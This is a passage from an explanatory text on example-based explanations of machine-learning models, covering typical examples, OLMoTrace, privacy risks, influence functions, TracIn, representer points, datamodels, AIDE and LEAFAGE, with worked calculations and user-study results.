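4. Build a typical image of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel.
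5. Rank the training images in the predicted class by how little they differ from the typical image within those patches, and show the best three.

The quantity to minimise in the last step is

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a training image, P is the typical image, and Mᵢ is 1 inside patch i and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and ρ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1.

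This formula does not include the image being explained, so if the method ranks the whole class, it will choose the same three examples for every image that the model labels "4". Ford and Keane also describe an ordinary search that first retrieves candidates, in which case the image would at least affect the shortlist. Either way, the method gives up some similarity to show clearer examples. Its choices were further from the image being explained than those of the ordinary search (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the typical image (4.14 against 5.55).

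In the user study, 98 people judged 36 predictions, half of which were wrong. One group saw three examples from the new method, and the other saw three from a twin-system that used contributions.

| Measure | Typical examples | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Accurate judgements | 70% | 65% |
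| Mistaken judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Time per prediction | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |

Participants who saw typical examples were faster and recognised errors better, without becoming more suspicious of correct predictions. They did not rate the explanations as more helpful, and their trust in and satisfaction with the system did not differ significantly from the other group's. Ford and Keane suggest this may be an advantage, since people judged better without trusting an unfamiliar system more.

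Typical examples probably helped because they make it obvious when an image doesn't match the predicted digit. When the model mistakes one digit for another, the nearest examples of the wrong digit are the ones that look most like the image, so they make the error seem reasonable. But a printed chart of Kannada digits might have helped in the same way without revealing anything about the model. The study had no such comparison and no group without examples, so it shows that the choice of examples affects people's judgements, not that the better choice explains the model more faithfully. The images were also clean and centred, and "typical" is harder to define for photographs or houses.

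### Matching a language model's words to its training text

A language model's training examples are documents, and there can be billions of them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the open model OLMo for exact matches to the model's answers. The data for one version has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

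The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence. This is quick because an index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the stretches with the rarest words, one for every 20 tokens, so a 458-token answer yields 23. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, merges any overlaps and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.5 seconds.

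In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool highlighted the phrase and showed web pages containing it. A user can open a page and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as a cause of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

That warning is needed because a common fact appears in many documents, and the model would probably have learned it without any one of them. If more than ten documents match, the tool shows a random ten. A model can also produce a familiar phrase from its general knowledge of the language. Liu and colleagues chose exact matches because they assumed that texts with the same wording are likely to have influenced the answer, but they tested only whether the documents were on the same topic. Showing that a document caused an answer would require measuring its influence,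 which the next section covers.

A match may also cover the least important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that such matching works well for memorised facts but does not explain how a model combined several sources.

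The lack of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested a search for the source of code after renaming the code's variables. Each new name broke the exact match into short fragments that many files share. The search did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far worse than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code.

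### The cost in privacy

A training example is often a record about a person. Showing house sales that are already public matters little, but patients and loan applicants may not have agreed to let their records be used to explain predictions about other people. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies and noted that explanations can breach privacy when they reveal such records. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare combination of age, illness and town can identify someone.

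Users can also combine many explanations to learn more about the training data than any one reveals. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tried to recover a training set this way, using explanations that show influential examples rather than similar ones. Random queries recovered few records, because a small number of unusual examples influenced most predictions and kept reappearing. The researchers then designed queries that avoided the influence of records they had already found, and recovered almost the entire dataset when the data had many features. People from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

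A similarity search leaks private information more directly. Someone who already knows a person's details can enter them as a query, and if the nearest example is identical, that person is very likely in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, this would reveal the person's diagnosis. Limiting the number of queries makes large-scale copying harder, but it doesn't prevent this attack, which needs only one query.

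A provider can instead show a constructed example, such as a median of many records. This avoids displaying any one person's record, but it loses the advantage that Nugent and Cunningham put first, that the case really happened.

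## Estimating which training examples influenced the prediction

A past sale can closely resemble an owner's house and still make no difference to the model's label for it. If the training data contain 40 almost identical sales, the model would probably give the same label if one of them were missing. To find out whether a particular sale mattered, we need to know what the model would have predicted if trained without it.

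### Removing an example and retraining

The direct way to measure a sale's influence is to remove it, retrain the model on the rest and compare the two models on the owner's house. The difference is the sale's leave-one-out influence. Researchers usually express it as a change in loss, because removing one example out of thousands rarely changes a predicted label but often shifts the model's confidence a little. The sale helped the prediction if the loss on the owner's house rises without it, and hurt the prediction if the loss falls.

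Scoring 2,000 sales this way takes 2,000 retrainings. That might be practical for a house model, which trains quickly, but retraining a large language model even once is beyond most budgets. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence estimates to study how language models generalise grammar, and even a partial check of those estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

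Leave-one-out influence would have drawbacks even with unlimited computing power. Chance differences between two training runs on the same data, such as the order of the examples, can hide the effect of removing one example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this problem and evidence that leave-one-out influence tends to miss the effects of groups. For example, each of the 40 similar sales has almost no leave-one-out influence, although removing all 40 could change the label.

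### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a technique from statistics to estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. They calculate how the model would respond if the example counted very slightly more or less, and extrapolate from there.

The derivation tracks the model's parameters θ, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss on training example z is L(z, θ). Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). The gradient with respect to the parameters is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

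1. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes the example, because it cancels z's share of the average.
2. The parameters shift by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where the slope is again zero: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small shift, each gradient is roughly its old value plus its rate of change times Δ. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, this leaves ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0. Here H is the rate of change of the average loss's gradient, and ∇²L is the same quantity for example z alone.
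4. The term containing both ε and Δ is much smaller than the others, so drop it and solve: Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Set ε to −1/n, then multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on the case being explained:

change in loss on the case ≈ (1/n) ∇L(case, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss. With a single parameter, the loss can be pictured as a valley with the trained model at the bottom, and the Hessian is one number, large if the valley is narrow and small if it is wide. With many parameters, the Hessian is a square table with a row and a column for each, and its entries show how changing one parameter alters the slope for another. Removing an example pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that push into a distance. In a narrow valley the parameters move only a little, because the other examples' losses would soon rise. Koh and Liang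 describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

### A model that predicts the mean

A model with one parameter, which always predicts the mean of its training data, is simple enough to check by hand. If the data are 1, 2 and 6, the model predicts 3. Without the 6, it predicts 1.5, so the true change from removing that example is −1.5.

To apply the formula, let the loss be half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², which the mean minimises. At θ = 3, its gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and its curvature is 1 everywhere. The estimated shift is therefore (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1.

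The missing half comes from the term dropped in step 4. When the 6 leaves, its share of the curvature leaves too, so the two remaining numbers offer only two-thirds of the original resistance. Dividing −1 by 2/3 gives exactly −1.5. In a larger dataset one example supplies a smaller share of the curvature, and the gap closes:

| Training data | True shift after removing one 6 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
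| One each of 1, 2 and 6 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Ten of each | −0.1034 | −0.1 |
| A hundred of each | −0.01003 | −0.01 |

The last step of the formula turns this shift into a change in loss, which depends on the case being predicted. With a hundred of each number, removing a 6 raises the loss by about 0.02 on a case whose true value is 5, so the 6 was improving that prediction. Removing it lowers the loss by about 0.01 on a case whose true value is 2.

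The mean is an unusually easy case because its loss has one lowest point and training reaches it. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions, since their losses can curve downwards in some directions and developers often stop training before the loss has settled. Koh and Liang add a constant to the curvature so that the inverse still exists, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite a finding that such fixes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect. The formula also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does not apply directly to the Cook County model, whose trees split houses at fixed thresholds.

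The Hessian's size is a further obstacle, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by multiplying it by a vector directly, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They repeat this step until they have H⁻¹∇L(case), which they calculate once per case and then compare with each training example's gradient. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) still describes the repetition as requiring a lot of time and memory.

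### How influence differs from similarity

A training example's influence on a prediction can differ from what its similarity to the input suggests. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of 7s reduced its confidence that another image was a 7, because the images differed so much in the features the model used. In a second experiment, a neural network correctly recognised a photograph of a fish, and some of the training images that had helped it most were of dogs.

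Koh and Liang's hospital example shows why a developer might want to know which training examples influenced a prediction. The model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted. Of the 24 young children in the data, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children in the training set, and the model then misclassified many children it had not seen. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

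### Following the training run

TracIn estimates influence from what happened during training, without the Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that training consists of small steps. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, or learning rate. The loss on the case being explained then falls by approximately

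η ∇L(case, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

Suppose the mean model predicts 3 and takes a step on the 6 with a learning rate of 0.1, which raises its prediction to 3.3. For a case whose true value is 5, the formula gives a fall in loss of 0.1 × (−2) × (−3) = 0.6, and the actual fall is 0.555. The TracIn score of the 6 for this case is the sum of these falls in loss over every step that used the 6. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

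Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The last checkpoint alone is a poor substitute because the losses have flattened and the gradients are small by the end of training, but *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only that one to save time. Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of a run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Early checkpoints also highlighted mislabelled photographs of deer and frogs, while later ones highlighted trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times.

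TracIn handles copies better than leave-one-out does. If a sale appears twice, both copies lower the loss during training, so both get credit. The checkpoint version gives them equal scores. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), an ideal step-by-step version almost certainly would not, because training reaches one copy before the other.

However, TracIn records only the immediate effect of each step, which later steps can undo. Methods based on unrolled training follow the effect to the end of the run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic formula, which takes the shift caused by leaving out an example at one step and multiplies it by (I − ηH) for every later step. Here η is the learning rate, H is the curvature, and I stands for no change. In the mean model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature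 of 1, each later step keeps 90% of the shift, so about 35% remains after ten steps. This calculation does not assume that training reached a minimum. It estimates what would have happened if this particular run had skipped the example, so chance differences between runs do not affect the result.

Two recent methods for this calculation need a detailed record of the training run. MAGIC replays the whole run and computes how the final loss depends on every example in it. SOURCE divides the run into segments and approximates the effect of each, which requires fewer stored checkpoints. Deng and colleagues add that earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's steps using running averages of past gradients. Their version, AdamW-influence, tracks those averages too. The remaining error grows with the learning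 rate and the number of steps left in the run.

### Splitting up the output, or retraining on many subsets

Representer points divide the model's output itself among the training examples. A neural network's last layer multiplies a list of features, which the earlier layers have computed, by a set of weights. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider training that adds a penalty λ‖weights‖² for large weights. When the slope of the total is zero, the weights must equal a weighted sum of the training examples' features. The score for a class is therefore a sum with one term per example:

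score = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Here f and fᵢ are the features of the case and of training example i, and αᵢ grows with how sensitive the loss on example i still is to the network's output after training. An example matters if it resembles the case and has a large αᵢ. The sign of its term shows whether the resemblance raised or lowered the score. Yeh and colleagues used the negative terms to investigate why a network had labelled an antelope a deer. Many training photographs contained an antelope and another animal but were labelled only with the other animal, which taught the network to score antelopes lower.

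Once the network was trained, the procedure took less than a minute on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It is fast because it treats the features from the earlier layers as fixed, so it misses any influence an example had on those layers. If the original training did not include the penalty the method requires, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original outputs, and the explanation then describes a close copy of the model.

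In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on the case being explained. They then fit a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each coefficient estimates the effect of including one example. This applies LIME's idea to training examples instead of words. The method needs no gradients, but Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. That takes about a week at the 40,000 networks a day they report for a machine with eight graphics processors. The same networks can be used to explain any number of cases. For half the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make models get the answer wrong.

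The coefficients describe how models trained this way tend to behave, but the one model that made the prediction may behave differently. In a later comparison, about 20% of the retrained models predicted a different class for an ambiguous photograph than the model being examined did.

The table sets out what each family estimates and what it needs in addition to the training data.

| Method | What the score estimates | What it needs | Main weakness |
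|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The effect of giving an example less weight | Gradients and curvature of the final model | Assumes that training reached a minimum |
| TracIn | How much steps on an example lowered the loss | Gradients at several checkpoints | Ignores what later steps did to the effect |
| Representer points | An example's share of the last layer's output | Last-layer features and a refitted last layer | Treats the earlier layers as fixed |
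| Datamodels | The average effect of including an example | The ability to retrain many thousands of times | Describes typical models, not this one |
| Unrolled training (SOURCE, MAGIC) | The effect of skipping an example in this run | Checkpoints and a record of the run | Heavy use of time, memory or disk |

### Making the calculation affordable for language models

A language model's gradient for one document can have billions of entries, and the training set may contain billions of documents. Random projection compresses each gradient to perhaps a few thousand entries by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. Comparisons between compressed gradients stay close to comparisons between the originals. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an alternative to datamodels that needs less computation, uses random projection. A developer can store the compressed gradients and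 reuse them for new cases, but the compression adds some noise to every score.

The Hessian also has to be approximated. K-FAC treats the curvature of each layer as the product of two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the two tables have only two million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC takes one extra pass over the training data and EK-FAC adds another. TrackStar instead estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. Both approaches ignore some interactions between parameters.

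In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed several of these methods on one B200, a graphics processor with 183 GB of memory. Each method scored 512 short training passages for 64 cases. The times exclude training the model.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
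| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | Ran out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |

Running time depends on the software as well as the method. The EK-FAC times are for Liu and colleagues' own library, and an existing library took about ten times as long on the two smaller models.

A real training set is far larger than 512 passages. On four H200 processors, the library ran a compressed EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model at 5.6 passages per second, with 512 tokens in each passage. At that rate, processing the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches for exact matches in seconds would take about 50 years. Researchers therefore score only a sample, such as the five million sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues drew. This means they cannot find influential sentences outside the sample.

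*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing gradients for each training example. The method briefly trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training passages whose losses differ most between the copies. It needs only the loss on each passage, which takes less computation than a gradient, but it assumes that training on the generated text affects a passage's loss as much as training on the passage affects the generated text's loss. It ranks passages by the size of the difference, not its sign, so it does not show whether a passage made the text more or less likely.

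### Why odd and mislabelled examples score highly

The examples at the top of an influence ranking are often strange because every gradient-based score above includes the gradient of the loss on the training example, which is large when the model fits the example badly. In simple probability models such as logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability the model gives to the label that was not recorded. Suppose two houses have the same features and the model gives both a 99% chance of being "high". If one is correctly recorded as "high" and a clerk mistakenly recorded the other as "low", the mistaken record has 99 times the influence of the correct one. In the mean model, the 6 also has the largest gradient because it is furthest from 3.

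A developer can clean data by ranking training examples by self-influence, which is each example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images this way with TracIn. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of the list, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points.

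The same sensitivity is a problem when explaining a single prediction. A badly fitted example can influence many predictions, so an owner might be shown the same misrecorded mansion as everyone else in the county. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length to keep outliers from dominating. RelatIF, a variant of the influence function, penalises examples that affect the whole model. Both approaches can hide a relevant outlier. If the owner's house is a converted church, for example, they might hide the only other converted church in the data.

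### Choosing a small set for the user's purpose

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, address this by keeping outliers only if they resemble the case. Their method starts with ordinary influence scores and sorts the training examples by two properties: whether the example pushed the model towards or away from its prediction, and whether its label matches that prediction. For a house that the model labels "high", this gives four groups:

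| Group | Effect on the prediction "high" | Recorded label | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Towards | "High" | The house is like these "high" ones |
| Support by contrast | Towards | "Low" | A "low" house would look more like these |
| Oppose | Away | "Low" | The house might be "low", like these |
| Oppose by contrast | Away | "High" | A "high" house would look more like these |

AIDE discards all but the extreme scores in each group. From the rest it picks a few examples, one at a time, to make this total as large as possible:

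Σ (α × size of influence + β × similarity to the case) + γ × diversity

Similarity is measured on the model's internal representations, as in the methods of the previous section. Diversity is high when the chosen examples differ from one another. Nematov and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8 and γ to 0.5 by trial and error, so other datasets may need different values.

The groups shown depend on what the user wants to do. Someone who accepts the prediction and wants the reasons for it sees the two supporting groups. Someone investigating an error sees all four, and someone with an unclear case sees Support and Oppose, one set for each possible label. This suits a developer who knows the right answer, but an owner who can't tell whether "high" is a mistake has no obvious way to choose which groups to view.

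In one case, a network mislabelled a photograph of a fish as "dog". The dog photographs that supported this prediction and the fish photographs that opposed it all included people, while the fish photographs in the "Support by contrast" category did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the network associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified fish photographs that included people. They did not test this idea by removing the person from the picture.

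They also tested whether explanations would uncover labelling rules planted in a set of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them spam, following the rule, and 22 not spam, breaking it. A good explanation of a new French message should show messages that follow the rule among the supporting examples and messages that break it among the opposing ones. The table gives the percentage of supporting examples that followed the rule, then the percentage of opposing examples that broke it.

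| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence function | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 99 / 90 | 93 / 91 | 59 / 25 |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 88 / 80 | 52 / 74 | 22 / 10 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | 90 / 87 | 85 / 86 | 31 / 15 |

RelatIF did badly because it treats examples that are hard to fit as outliers, and the planted messages were hard to fit. AIDE's advantage over the plain influence function is large only for the second rule. Since messages that share a rule tend to resemble each other, some of that advantage may come from the similarity term rather than from better estimates of influence.

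In a user study with 33 volunteers, between 67% and 88% agreed that AIDE's explanations helped them understand a prediction, depending on the task and their expertise. The volunteers saw no other method and did not have to predict what the model would do, so their answers don't show whether AIDE's four groups of examples explain more than a plain list.

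## Showing examples and feature importance together

LEAFAGE, the method behind the Ames display at the start, produces both feature scores and similar houses. It fits one linear model to the black box near the house being explained, then uses that model's weights both to score the features and to decide which past sales count as similar. If the linear model approximates the black box poorly, both the bars and the tables will be misleading.

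### One local model for both displays

The fullest account of the method is a master's thesis. Adhikari (2018), in *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, gives these steps, here for a house that the model labels "high":

1. Get the model's label for every house in the training data.
2. Find the nearest training house that the model labels "low", using ordinary distance.
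3. Collect the training houses closest to that "low" house, in equal numbers for each label. The number is a small multiple of the number of features, so five features and a multiple of ten would give 50 "high" houses and 50 "low" ones.
4. Fit a linear model that separates the two groups.
5. Score each feature from the linear model's weights.
6. Use the same weights to measure similarity, and show the five most similar houses with each label.

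The third step is the main difference from LIME, which gives most weight to altered copies close to the house. A very large house may have no nearby copies labelled "low", and a linear model cannot find a boundary from one label. LEAFAGE instead samples around the nearest part of the boundary. It also uses only real houses, which avoids LIME's unrealistic samples.

Adhikari concedes, however, that the explanation of an unusual case may not be faithful, because the training data has too few cases like it. The sample may also not be very local, since the Ames training set has about 730 houses and a sample of 100 is roughly one in seven of them.

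### Measuring similarity

The linear model holds only near the boundary where LEAFAGE fitted it, so its weights are a poor guide to distant houses. LEAFAGE therefore combines them with plain distance. For the house z and a past sale t, the distance is

b(t) = D(wᵀt, wᵀz) · D(t, z)

where D is ordinary distance and wᵀt is the sum of the sale's features, each multiplied by its weight. The first factor is small when the linear model scores the two houses alike, and the second is small when their features are alike.

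Suppose the two features are living area and age on a common scale, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the house is at (2, 1):

| Past sale | Plain distance | Difference in weighted sum | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ = (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| t₂ = (2, 3) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Plain distance selects t₁, while LEAFAGE selects t₂, which has the same living area as the house and differs only in age, a feature the model barely uses.

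Multiplying the two factors can rank a very different sale first. A sale at (1, 10) is smaller and much older than the house, but its weighted sum is 1.9, the same as the house's, because the differences in area and age cancel out. The first factor is then zero, so b is zero, and this sale ranks ahead of both others despite a plain distance of about 9.1.

The thesis adds the two parts instead: b(t) = √d · D(wᵀt, wᵀz) + D(t, z), where d is the number of features. The sale at (1, 10) then drops to last place, with a distance of 9.1. But t₁, the sale rejected under the product, is now narrowly closer than t₂, at 2.27 against 2.28. The house a reader sees would therefore depend on which formula the software used.

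### A feature score that depends on where zero is

LEAFAGE scores feature i as |wᵢzᵢ|, the size of its weight times its value. Suppose the linear model adds 0.02 for each square metre of living area and 0.01 for each later year of construction. For the Ames house, which has 184 square metres and was built in 1989, living area scores 3.68 and year of construction scores 19.89.

Suppose the assessor records the house's age in 2010 instead of its year of construction. The age is 21 and its weight is −0.01. The linear model's constant changes to compensate, so every prediction stays the same. But age scores only 0.21, so living area now has the longer bar.

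Neural networks have the same problem. For a linear model, the weights are the gradient, so wᵢzᵢ is an example of a score called gradient times input. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then constructed a second one for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The two networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients, but gradient times input produced different heatmaps for them. Shifting the pixels in a chosen pattern could even make a checkered box appear in the explanation of a digit.

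In the display that Adhikari showed to participants, year of construction had the longest bar for this house, followed by living area and quality. Since 1989 is a much larger number than 184 or 7, the ranking could result from how calendar years are numbered, unless the software rescaled the features first. Even after rescaling, the bars would still depend on where zero is, but zero would be at a more sensible point, such as the average house.

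One remedy is to multiply each weight by the difference between the house's value and a stated baseline, such as the average of the five "low" houses already on the page. If those houses have an average living area of 120 square metres and an average construction year of 1969, living area scores 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 and year of construction scores 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Recording age instead of year gives the same scores.

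LEAFAGE also drops the sign of each score. For a small house with an excellent finish, living area may push the label towards "low" and quality towards "high", but the chart would show two similar bars.

### Whose expectation the second table answers

Adhikari and colleagues present LEAFAGE's explanations as contrastive, aiming to take the user's expectations into account. The method uses the model's second choice as the foil, or expected outcome. Adhikari argues that any explanation of a two-label prediction is contrastive by definition.

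That makes the explanation contrastive, but it doesn't reveal what anyone expected. An owner who expected "low" sees the same tables as one who expected "high". The Ames model also has no label for a common expectation, something like "average", which the owner of a $175,000 house may well have had. To make high accuracy possible, Adhikari removed every house that sold for between $150,000 and $200,000 before training the model.

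When there are more than two labels, LEAFAGE builds the explanation only from training cases that the model gives either the predicted label or the foil. An interface could let users name the foil without changing any other step. But the method could still fail if a third label lies between the two. Suppose the model labels mid-priced houses "medium" and an owner asks why a house is "high" and not "low". The fitted line would run through the "medium" houses, where the model never switches directly from "low" to "high".

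### How well the local model matches the black box

Adhikari and colleagues compared LEAFAGE with LIME by checking how well each method's linear model reproduced the black box's labels on test cases. They scored this by AUC, the chance that the linear model ranks a random case with one label above a random case with the other. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

The comparison covered 36 combinations of a dataset and a type of black box. LIME scored significantly better in 11 of the 18 where the black box had a linear boundary, and LEAFAGE scored significantly better in 5 of the 18 where it had a non-linear one. LIME's samples cover the whole range of inputs, which probably helps when the boundary is straight everywhere. A larger comparison in the thesis had a similar result, with LIME significantly better in 13 of 27 linear cases and LEAFAGE in 7 of 27 non-linear ones.

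LEAFAGE's advantage on non-linear models is therefore limited, since it was not significantly better in most of those settings. On the hardest data, an artificial set with two heavily overlapping classes, both methods scored above 98% when the black box was linear but only in the sixties when it was not.

The test was also less local than its name suggests. In the thesis, the test area around each case grows until it contains 95% of the test cases with the other label. A linear model that perfectly matched the nearest part of the boundary could therefore score lower because it didn't fit a bend much further away.

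For the house model in the user study, LEAFAGE's average AUC was 98%. This supports the linear model's labels but not the feature importance shown in the bars, because recording a house's age instead of its year of construction would reorder the features without changing the AUC.

### What 86 people made of the displays

In the user study, Adhikari and colleagues asked people to imagine they were looking for a house and had an application that labelled each one "high" or "low". They recruited 114 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and kept the 86 who passed at least three of six attention checks. Everyone saw forty houses, ten with each of four displays: the label alone, the label with bars, the label with the two tables of similar houses, and the label with both.

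After each display, participants predicted how the model would label another, similar house. They also rated four statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Label only | Feature importance | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how it made the prediction | 3.66 (1.03) | 3.92 (0.85) | 4.07 (0.76) | 4.13 (0.80) |
| Enough information to decide | 3.43 (1.17) | 3.76 (0.97) | 4.02 (0.84) | 4.10 (0.83) |
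| Matches my own reasoning | 3.70 (0.96) | 3.78 (0.91) | 3.96 (0.86) | 3.93 (0.93) |
| More confident in my decision | 3.52 (1.10) | 3.68 (1.04) | 3.98 (0.86) | 3.98 (0.90) |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 8.40 (1.48) | 7.20 (1.66) | 8.83 (1.40) | 8.56 (1.68) |

Participants rated examples significantly higher than feature importance on all four statements, and adding the bars to the examples made no significant difference. Feature importance alone made people feel they understood the model better than the label alone did, but they predicted the model's labels significantly worse. The other three displays did not differ significantly in correct predictions.

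Participants could also answer "I do not know", and the thesis reports how often they did:

| Display | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 722 | 89 | 49 |
| Feature importance | 620 | 173 | 67 |
| Examples | 759 | 88 | 13 |
| Both | 736 | 101 | 23 |

Examples led to 37 more correct answers than the label alone, but only one fewer wrong answer. Almost all the extra correct answers came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. Feature importance nearly doubled the number of wrong answers. This may be because, according to their comments, participants found it hard to tell at what value a feature would change the label, which they needed to know to predict the next house's label.

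The gap could also come from the choice of houses, because each display had its own ten, which were the same for every participant. If the houses shown with bars had harder test questions, the bars would look worse than they are. Two unusually hard questions out of ten could produce a gap of about 100 correct answers, and a significance test that pools all 3,440 answers doesn't rule this out. Swapping the displays between houses would have separated the effect of the display from the effect of the questions.

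The questions were also easy overall. People who saw only the label were right 84% of the time, perhaps because most could guess that a large, new house would be "high". That left little room for any explanation to improve accuracy. Participants accepted 86% to 90% of the predictions, with no significant difference between displays. Many may have been checking the label against their own opinion, since 86% had looked into buying a house before.

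### Choosing explanations that fill each other's gaps

In the user study, people who saw examples beside feature scores made significantly more correct predictions than people who saw the scores alone, which is one reason to show both. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that people tend to read more into an explanation than it contains, so a second explanation should correct what they are likely to get wrong about the first. The paper builds on the group's earlier study of 200 people, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), in which participants over-interpreted explanations that were easy to understand, including feature importance.

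Xuan and colleagues give four criteria for a good pair of explanations. The second explanation should add something new, can be broader or more detailed than the first, and should not repeat much of it. The two should also share enough context for readers to connect them. Their main example is a prediction of heart attack risk. Feature scores show that cholesterol contributed most, so a patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation might recommend lower blood pressure and more exercise, which on its own could leave the patient thinking that cholesterol hardly matters.

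They also define the information gained from a second explanation Y, given a first explanation X, as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The shared amount should be low but not zero. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, while a counterfactual for one patient and a ranking of features for the whole model have too little in common. The formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation, because it leaves designers to choose how to measure H. Possible measures include the explanation's length and the number of features it mentions.

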